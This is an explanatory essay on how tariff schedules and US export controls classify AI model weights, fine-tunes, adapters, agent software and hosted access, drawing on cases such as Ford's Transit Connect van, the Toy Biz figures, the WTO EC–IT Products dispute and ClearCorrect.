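# Classifying AI Models, Fine-Tunes and Agents for Tariffs and Export Controls

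## How tariffs and export controls classify things, and what an AI model is made of

Governments classify traded items for both tariffs and export controls. Customs officers match an import to the line in a tariff schedule that sets its duty. Export control officers match an outgoing item to an entry on a list of sensitive goods, programs and know-how, and that entry helps determine whether the seller needs a licence. Both procedures were developed for things like lathes, chemicals and lamps, which are usually easy to identify. An artificial intelligence (AI) model is harder to classify because it is a file of numbers that also works as a program and embodies technical knowledge, and many customers use it over a network without receiving the file.

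Suppose a company in California supplies a model to a firm in Singapore. It might ship a drive with the whole model on it or let the customer download the model. It might send only a small file that alters a model the customer already has, or send no file and issue a password to a website. In each case an official has to decide whether anything has left the country, what it is and which entry describes it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations under US export rules, starting with "What is it?" The other four are the destination, the recipient, and the recipient's intended use and other activities.

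### Tariff headings and the rules for choosing between them

Most countries base their tariffs on the Harmonized System (HS), a classification of goods that the World Customs Organization maintains. An HS code has six digits. The first two identify the chapter, the first four the heading, and all six the subheading. Each country may add more digits for duty rates and statistics. For example, Chapter 85 covers electrical machinery, and heading 8523 within it covers discs, tapes and solid-state storage devices.

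Six General Rules of Interpretation (GRIs) govern the choice. Officials apply the first four in order, moving to the next rule only when the earlier ones do not settle the classification.

1. The words of the headings decide, together with the legal notes to each section and chapter. Chapter titles exist "for ease of reference only", in the words of the international text that Bangladesh Customs' *General Rules for the Interpretation of the Harmonized System* reprints.
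2. A heading also covers an unfinished article that already has the essential character of the finished one, an article that arrives in pieces, and mixtures of a named material with other materials.
3. If two or more headings still fit, the more specific description wins. If neither is more specific, officials classify a mixture, a composite good or a retail set by the component that gives it its essential character. If that fails too, they take whichever heading comes last in numerical order.
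4. Goods that fit no heading go with the goods they most resemble.
5. Special provisions deal with cases and packing materials.
6. Officials repeat the exercise among the subheadings of the heading they have chosen.

Essential character, the feature that gives a composite good its identity, causes much of the difficulty. Tandom's *Tariff classification for products with mixed materials and components*, a vendor's guide, describes it as the most-litigated provision in the schedule. Crowell & Moring's *Customs Ruling of the Week* (2022), a law firm's account, covers an ordinary US ruling on an outdoor gift set that included windproof matches, wax-coated tinder and a plastic bellows with an electric motor. The items belonged under different headings but were sold in one retail package, so US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) applied the third rule. The World Customs Organization's guidance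 lists factors to weigh: the nature of each component, its bulk, quantity, weight or value, and its role in the use of the whole. These factors can favor different components, since the most expensive one may not be the most important to the product's use.

Applying the factors also requires evidence. In the Court of International Trade's *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2002), an importer and the government disagreed over whether toys with a built-in projector were dolls or "other toys". The court accepted that the toys were composite goods but refused to rule for either side, because it could not yet tell from the record what gave them their essential character.

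Headings also differ in whether they depend on a good's use. Heading 6601 covers umbrellas, whatever their owners do with them. Heading 7013 covers glassware "of a kind used for" the table, the kitchen, the office and similar purposes, so an official has to find out how people use that kind of glassware. US law distinguishes principal-use headings, which depend on how buyers generally use goods of that class, from actual-use headings, which require the importer to show how the particular shipment was used. A general-purpose AI model would be hard to classify under any use-based heading, since the same model drafts letters and writes software.

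An importer who is unsure can ask CBP for a binding ruling before the goods arrive. One who disagrees with a decision afterwards can file a protest, as Alcatel Submarine Networks did over a duty exemption for optical fibre tubes (U.S. Customs Service, *HQ 560820*, 1998). The importer can then go to the Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court that decides classification afresh rather than just checking whether the agency was reasonable. Further appeals go to the Federal Circuit. In *The Pomeroy Collection, Ltd. v. United States* (2003), a dispute over lamps, that court deferred to customs rulings only to the extent of their "power to persuade". An importer who wins gets the overpaid duty back.

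### How US export controls classify an item

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. *Export Control Classification Number*, an archived US government guide, states that the codes used in the EAR are unrelated to HS codes.

An exporter first checks whether an item is subject to the EAR. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover every item in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere, with some exclusions. They also cover certain foreign-made items, including direct products of specified US technology or software and items that contain more than a minimal share of controlled US content, generally 25 percent by value, or 10 percent for a few heavily restricted countries. Items controlled exclusively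 by another agency are excluded, so BIS's *Commerce Control List Order of Review* directs exporters to check the US Munitions List, the State Department's stricter list of defence articles, before the Commerce list. An item that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence, but BIS could require one.

The most important exclusion for AI covers published material. Unclassified technology or software is "published", and generally outside the EAR, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on an open website. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, will usually qualify, although a licence that limits redistribution could raise doubts. BIS has narrowed this exclusion before, and still controls some published encryption software, as well as files ready for use in a machine tool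 or 3D printer to make a gun.

BIS divides the Commerce Control List into ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, and each category into the same five groups: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 4D993, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the D for software. The 9 after the letter marks a control that the United States imposes on its own, in this case for anti-terrorism reasons. A 0 there would mark a national security control. The remaining digits help to distinguish the entry from its neighbours. Each entry also lists its reasons for control and any exceptions to the licence requirement. The exporter looks up those reasons on a chart of countries to see whether the destination requires a licence.

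The entries can be very narrow. Entry 4D993 of *The Commerce Control List*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the regulations), includes software that generates source code automatically, but only from data acquired online from external sensors that appear on the list. A chatbot that writes a program in reply to a typed request does not seem to fit that description.

If an item is subject to the EAR and no ECCN describes it, its designation is EAR99, which BIS calls a "basket" category. Most EAR99 items can go to most destinations without a licence.

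#### Software, technology and release

Group D and group E depend on two definitions that are important for AI. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines software as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program as "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" that a computer can execute, directly or after conversion. Technology is information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, and it can take the form of blueprints, manuals, "models, formulae, tables" or spoken advice. Anything else a person can ship is a commodity.

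Technology related to a listed product is generally controlled only if it is "required", meaning that it is peculiarly responsible for the product's controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together reach only 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings the product up to the 400 MHz threshold, so only D and E are required technology. BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes* add that required technology stays controlled even when someone applies it to a lesser product. They also provide a broad licence exception for mass-market software, with no equivalent for technology.

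An export includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also includes a deemed export, which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats that release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Source code is the program as a programmer writes it. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* defines object code as the compiled file of machine-readable instructions, which the deemed export rule does not cover. A release happens when inspection reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. Sending or storing a file abroad under end-to-end encryption is not an export if the encryption meets set standards, no third party gets the means to decrypt the file, and the sender does not deliberately store it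 in a restricted country.

#### Who decides, and what classification leaves open

Exporters mostly classify their own items, and BIS holds them responsible for the result. A firm may use the maker's classification, work it out from the control list or file a formal request with BIS. BIS normally limits a request to six items and expects technical specifications and a recommended ECCN, or an explanation of why the applicant could not reach one. The regulations give BIS 14 calendar days to answer, or 30 for an advisory opinion on a question such as whether a particular sale needs a licence. A BIS classification does not establish that the item is subject to the EAR, and a favourable opinion on a sale does not oblige BIS to grant the licence later.

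Some export controls apply however an item is classified. Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons uses, to certain military-intelligence users, and to companies that the government has listed by name. BIS can also tell a single firm that a specific transaction now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. If the goods are already on their way, the firm must stop the shipment until it has the licence. The Commerce Department used a letter of this kind in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. An EAR99 designation is therefore a weaker assurance than a tariff ruling, because it settles how the item is classified but not who may receive it.

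Export controls call for extra caution because of what they protect. When customs officers choose the wrong heading, the treasury or the importer loses money, and a later bill or refund can recover most of it. An export control exists to keep a capability away from someone, and once a foreign military has a copy of a file, no court can get it back. The legal remedies differ accordingly. Importers get a fresh decision from a specialist court, while the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempted BIS's export control functions from the general statute for challenging federal agencies. Too much caution also does harm, because a firm that waits for a licence it did not need may lose the customer to a foreign rival and has no refund to make up for the loss.

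### The parts of an AI model

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how an AI model is made. A developer first designs the architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that will turn an input into an output, and writes it as computer code. At this stage the outputs are nearly meaningless. Training then feeds large amounts of data through the program while an algorithm adjusts its numerical parameters, the weights, until the outputs improve. BIS regarded the weights as the valuable part because architectures are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, while training a new set of weights can be much harder.

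The code produces gibberish without the weights. The weights are a very long table of numbers and are of little use without the code, although a competent engineer can often rebuild it. The weights are also easy to move, since a model with 70 billion of them, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a cheap drive.

A fine-tune is what results when someone trains an existing model further, often on a small and specialised set of data. In a full fine-tune the architecture and the number of weights usually stay the same, and the values shift. Customers need not exchange the whole file to get this effect. In a common method, low-rank adaptation, the developer freezes each large grid of weights $W$ and trains two thin grids, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the correction:

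$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. The resulting file, called an adapter, does nothing by itself, but a recipient who has the base model can add the adapter to it to obtain the fine-tune.

Models are usually compressed by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits instead of sixteen, the 140-gigabyte model shrinks to roughly 35 gigabytes. Almost all of the stored file changes, so its digital fingerprint no longer matches the original's, but the compressed model often behaves much like the original.

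Distillation leaves even less of a trace. A developer asks one model many questions and trains another on the answers. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities, but it can have a different architecture and need not contain any of the original's weights. The developer needs only the original's answers, not its weights.

Agent software is separate from the model and lets it use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The software typically sends the model a task, runs any tool requested in the reply, returns the result to the model and repeats these steps until the task is finished. It may also keep a memory of earlier steps and limit what the model can access. The agent software can run on the customer's computer while the model runs somewhere else.

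That last arrangement relies on hosted access. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and the customer sends text through a website or programming interface and gets text back.

### Why several categories fit at once

A customs officer would classify a portable drive containing an AI model as a storage device. Heading 8523 covers storage devices whether or not they hold a recording, so the first rule of interpretation settles the matter. A test of essential character would be hard to apply, because the drive supplies all of the bulk and the model nearly all of the value. If the importer installs the same model in a server or a robot, the officer will ordinarily classify the machine.

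Export control has no such shortcut, since it covers intangible things directly. Weights fit imperfectly into both of the likely categories, software and technology. BIS, in the *Framework*, described AI models as "software programs", which is a fair description of the weights and the code running together. But a weights file alone contains no sequence of instructions, only the numbers that the instructions operate on. The case for technology is that nobody can operate the model without the weights, and the definition of technology extends to information in the form of models and tables. But that definition applies most naturally to knowledge of how to make or run some other thing, such as the drawings for a pump, and weights look more like the pump. Although the *Framework* described models as programs, it placed weights under ECCN 4E091, where the E stands for technology.

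Under a third reading, weights fall outside the EAR altogether. BIS does not apply the EAR to information that does not meet the definition of technology, and a lawyer could argue that weights are neither instructions nor know-how. The argument looks weak because a user plainly needs the weights to operate the model, but the wording leaves some room for it.

The choice has consequences inside the laboratory. Suppose an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa opens a weights file in San Francisco. If the weights are technology subject to the EAR, that may be a deemed export to India, and the ECCN determines whether it needs a licence. If the weights are more like object code, the deemed export rule does not apply. Weights resemble object code in that no one can read them and see what the program does, but they also resemble source code because developers work on them directly to change the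 model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order, concludes that access to weights is "probably a technology release", citing the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

Files derived from another model also raise the question of whether they are new items. BIS, in a note to the definition of technology, treats a modified design as a new item. Read strictly, that would make every fine-tune a new item for its maker to classify, however small the change. An adapter is even harder to classify because it holds well under one percent of the numbers in the finished model, but for a customer who has the base model, it may be everything that separates an ordinary model from a sensitive one. By analogy with the 400 MHz example, the adapter would be the "required" part and the base model would not. A distilled model presents the opposite problem because it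 can share abilities with a controlled original without sharing any content.

Agent software is the easiest piece to classify, because it is an ordinary program that fits the definition of software. But its classification shows little about what the agent can do when most of the agent's ability comes from weights on another machine.

It is unclear whether hosted access involves any item to classify. BIS (2016) revised its definitions to deal with electronic transmission and cloud computing, and according to a Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained at the time that merely potential access to technology is not a release. A customer who types a prompt never views the weights, the architecture or the source code. The government's best reply may be that enough answers can help someone build a rival model, a process called distillation. The essay responds that engineers can also reverse-engineer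 object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed export rule leaves it out. Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that a single answer might itself be technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. A reply that explained how to machine a controlled turbine part could then need a licence even if the login did not.

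## Goods with two functions in tariff law, from Ford's van to multifunction printers

An AI model could fit an unusual number of categories, but customs officers have long dealt with goods that fit two. A van can carry people or parcels, and an office printer may also copy and fax. If the two headings have different duties, importers will try to get the good classified under the one with the lower duty, and a government that wants to protect its own manufacturers may try to move it to the one with the higher duty. Judges then have to decide whether classification depends on the good's condition at the border, the purpose its maker intended, or its main function.

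### Ford's removable seats

In 2009 Ford began importing the Transit Connect, a small van, into the United States from its factory in Turkey. The duty depended on which of two tariff headings applied. It was 2.5 percent under heading 8703, which covers motor vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and 25 percent under heading 8704, which covers motor vehicles "for the transport of goods". On a van worth $20,000, the difference was $4,500.

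Ford entered the vans as passenger vehicles. Judge Wallach (2019) set out the undisputed facts for the Federal Circuit in *Ford Motor Company v. United States*. The vans in the lawsuit arrived in Baltimore on 26 December 2011. Each had a second row of seats with seat belts, sliding side doors with windows and child locks, carpeted footwells, and rear coat hooks. After the vans cleared customs but before they left the port, workers removed the second row and its belts. They bolted a steel panel over the footwells and laid a cargo mat on top, and in some vans they replaced the side windows with solid panels. Ford recycled the seats or threw them away, and customers received two-seat cargo vans.

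Ford also sold a passenger version, the Transit Connect 9, which kept its back seats. The sixth digit of the vehicle identification number showed which vans the port crew should convert.

Ford made the disposable seats cheaper over time. The first vans had rear seats much like those Ford later put in the passenger version. Partway through the 2010 model year, Ford removed the head restraints and the mechanism for tumbling the seat. The next version left out four of the seven lumbar support wires in the seat back and the black paint on the visible metal, and it used a cheaper fabric that did not match the front seats. Ford's engineers concluded that the new fabric and the missing wires did not affect compliance with federal safety standards. Ford did not test the seats on consumers, who were not expected to sit in them.

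U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *HQ H220856* (2013) traces the dispute to import specialists in Baltimore who, while reviewing one of Ford's entries, noticed that the company was converting its "passenger" vans for cargo immediately after importation. CBP reclassified the vans under heading 8704 and charged 25 percent duty. Ford protested, lost and went to court.

In 2017 Judge Mark Barnett of the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled for Ford, finding that it had engaged in legitimate tariff engineering. Barnett considered the van as it arrived. It had the chassis and drivetrain of the Ford Focus, a passenger car, and it closely resembled the passenger version of the Transit Connect. The back seat was "still a seat, albeit a cheaper and, perhaps, less attractive one". In Barnett's view, heading 8703 did not depend on use, so the court did not need to consider what Ford or its customers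 intended, and it did not matter that the seats were removed after importation.

### The right to design for a lower duty

Tariff engineering means designing a product to meet the terms of a heading with a lower duty. American courts have allowed it since the nineteenth century, and the leading case concerned brown sugar.

In the 1870s the United States taxed imported sugar by color. Officials compared each shipment with the "Dutch standard", a row of sealed glass bottles of sugar, numbered from dark to nearly white. The duty was 1.75 cents a pound on sugar no lighter than number 7 and higher on lighter grades. The standard had worked well enough when refiners boiled cane juice in open pans, because darker sugar was then usually poorer. But vacuum pans and centrifuges let refiners make sugar that was both dark and rich, so color was no longer a reliable guide to quality.

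In 1879 the Treasury told its officers to charge sugar as a lighter grade if it appeared to be number 7 or darker in color but a chemical test showed more than a set percentage of crystallizable sugar. An importing firm, S. & W. Welsh, sued for the difference in duty. The New York customs collector replied that refiners had darkened the sugar on purpose to avoid the duty.

In *Merritt v. Welsh* (1881), the Supreme Court sided with the importers. Justice Bradley wrote that Congress could have used color or chemical strength as the test and had plainly chosen color. If color had become a poor guide to quality, only Congress, not customs officers, could change the law. Even if the darkening was deliberate, he asked, "has not a manufacturer a right to make his goods as he pleases?" The government would lose some revenue until Congress acted, but merchants would know what they owed.

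Bradley's rule was limited to coloring done during manufacture. The trial judge let the collector try to prove that someone had colored the sugar after it was finished, but the collector had no such proof. The collector did offer evidence that refiners put molasses in the pan late in the process, after the mass had turned to sugar, but the judge excluded it because manufacture was not yet over. The line is rather formal, since a refiner could darken the sugar in the last stage of manufacture and owe the lower duty, while a merchant who stained the same sugar in a warehouse might be committing fraud.

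In *United States v. Citroen* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court said that officials must classify an article by examining it "in the condition in which it is imported". It added that an importer may have goods made in a particular way to get a lower rate, but may not escape a duty "by disguise or artifice".

Ford's rear seats are hard to classify under that distinction. They were real seats, installed at the factory, and they met safety standards, so they were part of the manufactured article, like the molasses. But Ford removed them as soon as the van cleared customs, while the sugar kept its dark color until someone ate or refined it.

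### Intended use and the reversal

In June 2019 the Federal Circuit reversed the trade court and put the vans under heading 8704. It relied on the wording of heading 8703, not on disguise or artifice. The trade court had rejected the government's argument that the seats were an artifice. Wallach left that point undecided in a footnote, though the opinion elsewhere describes the seats as "sham rear seats".

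An *eo nomine* heading names a thing rather than a use. Judges do not normally add a use requirement to such a heading unless the name itself implies a use. The Federal Circuit decided that "principally designed for the transport of persons" implies a use, because to design something for a purpose is to intend it for that purpose. It drew on its 1994 decision classifying the Nissan Pathfinder, a sport utility vehicle, as a passenger vehicle. That decision required the purpose of carrying people to outweigh the purpose of carrying goods, and allowed judges to consider the reasons behind design decisions.

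The court then considered three groups of evidence. The van's structure mostly favored Ford because the engine type and front-wheel drive were more common on passenger vehicles, and the body had side windows and no barrier behind the driver. The fittings weighed against Ford. The rear had no air vents, speakers, handholds or side airbags, the cargo floor was bare painted metal, and the seats were temporary. CBP had found that workers needed less than a minute to remove the seats and under five minutes to cover the floor.

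The evidence about use was the most damaging to Ford. Ford built every van to order, and before the vans in the lawsuit were ordered or built, it had hired a firm at the port to remove and discard every second-row seat. Its brochures advertised the van with two seats and 129.6 cubic feet of cargo space. Its market research found that the vehicle had "little appeal as a personal use vehicle". Ford had also considered taping some side windows in place so that the port crew could remove them more easily, but it dropped the idea.

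Ford objected that this violated the rule about condition as imported. The court replied that a judge may still consider what an importer planned before the goods arrived. That is a fair answer for the contract and the brochures, which show what Ford meant the van to be. But the opinion also cites the work at the port as evidence of intended use, so what an importer does after clearance can help establish what the good was when it landed. On this reasoning, two vans that were identical at the dock could belong under different headings if one maker planned to sell its van with the back seats and the other planned to scrap them.

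The ruling is fairly narrow. The court described heading 8703 as one of "the very limited circumstances" in which a heading that names a thing also calls for evidence of intended use. It distinguished an earlier case about bicycles because the tariff wording was slightly different. That tariff had a separate line for bicycles "not designed for use with" wide tires. An importer of bicycles with narrow tires wanted the court to consider what the manufacturer intended, but the court refused because the frames could take wide tires regardless of that intent.

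Readers of the decision disagreed about how it affected tariff engineering, the practice of designing products to qualify for a lower duty. *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a customs lawyer's blog post, argues that the law on this practice is unchanged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*, records that the Chamber joined the National Association of Manufacturers in urging the Supreme Court to hear Ford's appeal, on the ground that the decision departed from settled principles of classification. The Supreme Court declined in June 2020. The blog post is right about the doctrine, since the Federal Circuit never questioned a manufacturer's freedom to design for a lower duty. The business groups still had reason to worry, because an importer can no longer rely on the physical product alone when a tariff heading covers goods "designed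 for" a particular use.

In March 2024, about fifteen years after the first imports, Ford agreed to pay $365 million, on top of the higher duty, to settle the government's claims for civil penalties. The claims concerned hundreds of thousands of Transit Connects, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. Reuters' *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024) dates the imports to between April 2009 and March 2013 and reports that Ford admitted no liability and strongly disagreed with many of the government's characterizations. The government had also accused Ford of understating the vans' value, so the total does not show how much Ford paid over the seats. The settlement did not resolve whether the seats were a disguise, an argument that the trade court had rejected and the Federal Circuit had not reached.

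### Claws, wings and the meaning of a doll

Physical features counted for much more in the Toy Biz litigation, which concerned plastic figures of the X-Men and other Marvel Comics characters. The figures were imported from China in 1994, when the duty was 12 percent on dolls and 6.8 percent on other toys. An earlier opinion left open whether figures with a built-in projector were dolls or "other toys". The Court of International Trade decided the question for the whole range in January 2003.

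The government argued that the figures had heads, hair, muscles, clothes, a gender and often a nationality, and that a few claws and robotic eyes did not outweigh these human features. Under the previous tariff schedule, courts had accepted a broad idea of a doll, and one had classified G.I. Joe as a doll. But the new heading covered dolls "representing only human beings", and Judge Judith Barzilay read "only" to mean that even one non-human feature took a figure out of the heading. Wolverine's claws and wolf-like ears therefore made him an "other toy". By the same logic, a doll with wings is an angel and is subject to the lower rate.

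An officer can apply a test of this kind by looking at the toy, but that was not quite enough for Longshot, whose figure looked like a young man with long blond hair and some knives. To take Longshot out of the doll heading, Barzilay also relied on the facts that the public knew these characters as mutants and that the packaging presented them that way. Barzilay added that a label alone would not be enough, because any importer could then escape the doll duty by declaring a toy non-human. By then the dispute was only about refunds, since the United States had already cut the duty on all toys to zero.

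### When a government reclassifies

Ford and Toy Biz were importers looking for a lower rate. In *EC – IT Products*, a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government moved products into headings with higher rates because the products had acquired new functions.

The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 committed its members to end duties on a long list of technology products. The countries that joined at the start accounted for about 92 percent of world trade in those products. The first of the agreement's two attachments lists HS headings. The second describes products in words and makes them duty-free "wherever they are classified", so that a member could not take back the concession by moving a product to another heading. The European Union (EU) copied these descriptions into its schedule of commitments.

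Over the next decade, computer monitors gained sockets for DVD players, the set-top boxes that connect televisions to a network gained hard disks for recording, and printers learned to copy, scan and fax. The EU decided that some of these products were now consumer goods or photocopiers and charged duty on them. The trade journal AJOT's *EU loses in WTO information technology row* gives the rates as 6 to 14 percent and puts EU imports of the three products at about $11 billion. The United States, Japan and Taiwan brought a complaint in 2008.

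The EU's duty on a monitor could depend on its sockets, its controls, and the size and proportions of its screen. WTO's *European Communities and Its Member States* (2010), the panel report in the case, reproduces the EU's notes to its customs officers. To stay duty-free, a monitor had to be capable of taking a signal only from a computer. It could not have an infrared receiver for a remote control, a channel button, or a DVI or HDMI socket for digital video. The duty on any other monitor was 14 percent, though by 2010 the EU had suspended it for color liquid crystal screens measuring up to 22 inches diagonally, in certain proportions.

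#### The argument from new products

The EU argued that it had made its promises in 1996 with the technology of that time in mind. It said that a monitor that could also show television was a new product its negotiators had never considered, and that a duty-free product could move to a dutiable product's heading if it took on that product's functions. In the EU's view, members could add such products to the agreement through its procedure for reviewing the product list.

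The EU's argument has some merit. A government that gives up its duty on computer monitors has not obviously given up its duty on televisions, and the agreement provided for periodic reviews to account for new technology. But when the panel reported, 14 years after the agreement, the members had never agreed to expand the list. Under the EU's approach, a product could lose its duty-free status as soon as an engineer improved it and then remain dutiable indefinitely. Susan Schwab, then the US trade representative, said that very few products would qualify if the agreement covered only the technology of 1996.

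#### Why the panel disagreed

The panel ruled against the EU on all three products in August 2010. Conconi and Howse (2012) explain in *Panel Report on EC–IT Products* that its reasons differed by product.

The EU had promised duty-free entry for displays in a broad description, which covered flat panel displays of several technologies "for products falling within this agreement" and did not exclude displays that had other functions too. The panel reasoned that a government may write such limits into its commitments, but a panel should not add them afterwards. It also doubted that multifunction monitors were new, since negotiators in 1996 already knew of monitors that could take signals from more than one source. Even if the monitors had been new, that would have been of "limited relevance", because the question was whether the description covered them.

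The set-top box concession covered boxes "which have a communication function" and contain a modem for reaching the internet. The EU excluded boxes that could also record, and boxes that went online through newer connections such as Ethernet or wireless. The panel found that a box with a communication function can have other functions too, and it took "modem" to mean anything that does a modem's job. The Office of the US Trade Representative had sought a broader reading. Its *Executive Summary of U.S. First Written Submission* (2009) argued that a box with the listed attributes qualified for duty-free treatment, and compared the case to an old dispute over gramophone records in which the governments had also left the name of the product unqualified. The panel instead held that a box could acquire so many other functions that it was no longer, in essence, a set-top box with a communication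 function, and that customs officers would have to judge this case by case from the product's objective characteristics at the border.

The EU's promise on printers referred to an HS subheading, so the panel had to interpret the tariff itself. The subheading covered units "of a kind solely or principally used" with a computer. The EU argued that a machine used mainly as a photocopier did not qualify, and it judged this by the performance of the copying function. The panel thought this ignored the words "of a kind". In its view, an official should consider what the machine's physical characteristics show about its design and intended use, not how a particular office uses it. The panel also found that the photocopier subheading covered only older machines that copy through lenses and mirrors, so it excluded every printer that copies digitally.

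These readings are not fully consistent. The panel defined a modem by its function, which kept new technology within the duty-free description, but it defined a photocopier by its mechanism, which excluded new technology from the dutiable one. Both choices helped the complainants. The panel had a reason for the difference, because the official notes on photocopiers described particular optical parts, but the outcome depended heavily on how much engineering detail drafters had written down years before.

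The panel also found no consistent customs practice that could settle the meaning of either the set-top box description or the printer subheading. National authorities within the EU had not always followed the European Commission's view of multifunction printers, and at least one US port director had contradicted customs headquarters.

The EU also argued that some of its notes were only guidance and left national officers free to decide. The panel rejected this because the Commission clearly expected officers to follow the notes and could take action against member states that did not. Conconi and Howse agree with the panel, arguing that a firm deciding whether to add a feature needs to know in advance whether it will bring a 14 percent duty, and that doubt alone can discourage the investment. They also suspect protectionism, since the EU had insisted in 1996 on keeping televisions out of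 the agreement to shield Dutch and French manufacturers. They concede, though, that the evidence of lobbying over the later duties is anecdotal.

The EU did not appeal. The European Commission's *Tariff Treatment of Certain Information Technology Products* records that WTO members adopted the report in September 2010 and the EU confirmed in October that it would comply. The EU also renewed its call to reform the agreement, according to AJOT's *EU accepts WTO ruling on technology goods*, and an EU diplomat complained that litigation over a few products should not distract from negotiations over many.

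### Three tests for one multipurpose item

Suppose a company imports tablet computers with a slot for bank cards. A distributor will install restaurant software on most of them after they clear customs, and waiters will use them to take orders and payments. The tablets can also play films and browse the web. Assume one tariff heading covers computers and another, with a higher duty, covers cash registers.

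Under the test of condition at import, an officer examines the good as it arrives. The officer counts a tablet's card slot but not the restaurant software that will be installed later. The evidence is in front of the officer, and identical tablets get the same answer whoever imports them. Ford tried to exploit the test's weakness, which is that an importer can add a feature that will not last, or leave out the part that matters and install it a day later. With software, this costs almost nothing because it doesn't require physical work such as unbolting a seat.

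Under an intended-use test, the officer needs paperwork as well as the tablet. The Ford decision shows that this includes the order book, the brochures, the market research and any contract for work after arrival. If the importer has already hired the distributor to turn every tablet into a till, the officer has a good case for the cash register heading. But the importer holds most of these records, and collecting them takes time. CBP took about eleven months from opening its investigation of Ford to issuing a ruling, even though its officers could watch the vehicle being converted. The test also works badly when the maker has no single purpose in mind. A company that sells the same tablet to restaurants, schools and airlines intends it for all of those uses, and the developer of a general-purpose AI model also intends many uses.

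"Intended use" can also mean two different things. The Federal Circuit inferred it partly from what Ford wrote, signed and advertised, while the WTO panel wanted officials to infer it from the machine's objective physical characteristics. Under the panel's approach, the card slot might suggest a till and the large color screen a computer, but officials would not consider the contract with the distributor.

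A principal-function test requires the officer to rank the tablet's functions. Under the HS notes on machinery, officials generally classify a machine with several functions by its principal one. The officer might compare how much of the hardware serves each function, how much each adds to the price, or how buyers generally use such tablets. These measures can give different results, because the card reader may be a small part of the tablet's cost but the only reason a restaurant buys it. The EU tried to make the comparison more objective by setting performance thresholds for copying on multifunction printers, but a threshold needs revision whenever the printers get faster. A software update can also change the ranking by giving the tablet a new main use, even if the hardware stays the same.

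Some items have no principal function, so their classification depends on a tie-breaking rule, such as the HS rule of using the last applicable heading in numerical order. For vans, the U.S. government argued in a brief after the Ford appeal that a vehicle equally capable of carrying people and goods belongs under heading 8704, with the 25 percent duty. The importer has to show that the vehicle is mainly for carrying passengers.

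## Whether a digital file is a good

The restaurant software in that example might never pass a customs officer, because the distributor can download it. If it came from abroad on a disc, the officer would have the disc to classify. Its treatment under customs law therefore depends on whether a file is a good at all, and whether it is still one when nothing physical carries it. The same questions apply to AI model weights, which developers can send on a physical medium or as a download.

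### Teeth designed in Pakistan

The Federal Circuit's opinion in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (2015) describes how ClearCorrect, an American company, made clear plastic aligners that straighten teeth in small steps. Staff in the United States scanned a model of the patient's teeth and sent the scan to an affiliate in Pakistan. Workers there moved each tooth on screen to its final position, made a digital model for each step, and sent the models back electronically. The American company then 3D-printed each model and molded an aligner from it.

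A competitor, Align Technology, held patents on such methods and complained to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930. That section covers unfair acts, including patent infringement, in importing "articles". No physical object had come from Pakistan, and the Commission held that ClearCorrect's infringement inside the United States did not violate section 337. Align's case therefore depended on whether the incoming files were articles.

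In April 2014 the Commission decided that digital files were articles. It relied on a 1924 Webster's dictionary that defined an article as a thing of a particular class or kind, and reasoned that this covered anything people import, buy and sell. It also relied on the law's purpose. A Senate report of 1922 had called the provision broad enough to prevent "every type and form of unfair practice", and Congress had strengthened it in 1974 by adding cease-and-desist orders. One commissioner, David Johanson, dissented.

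The Federal Circuit reversed in November 2015 by two votes to one. Chief Judge Prost held that "articles" means "material things". Nearly all the dictionaries in the record defined the word that way, and the rest of the statute made little sense otherwise. The statute lets the government seize articles and requires officials to alert ports of entry, but nobody can seize a transmission or stop it at a port. Every item in the original act's 95 pages of tariff schedules was a physical thing. Prost also found that the Commission had misquoted the Senate report by omitting the words "in the importation of goods" without marking the omission. Judge O'Malley, concurring, thought that if Congress had wanted a trade agency to regulate the internet, it would have said so expressly.

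Judge Newman, dissenting, pointed to another section of the same act, under which "article" includes "any commodity, whether grown, produced, fabricated, manipulated, or manufactured". Newman argued that Congress could not have meant to exclude technologies not yet invented. Enforcement would not have been difficult in this case, since the Commission could order the American importer to stop. The majority's rule also had the odd result that the Commission could block infringing software on a CD-ROM but not the same software sent over a wire. US export officials made a similar distinction in the 1990s, when they treated encryption code in a printed book differently from the same code on a diskette.

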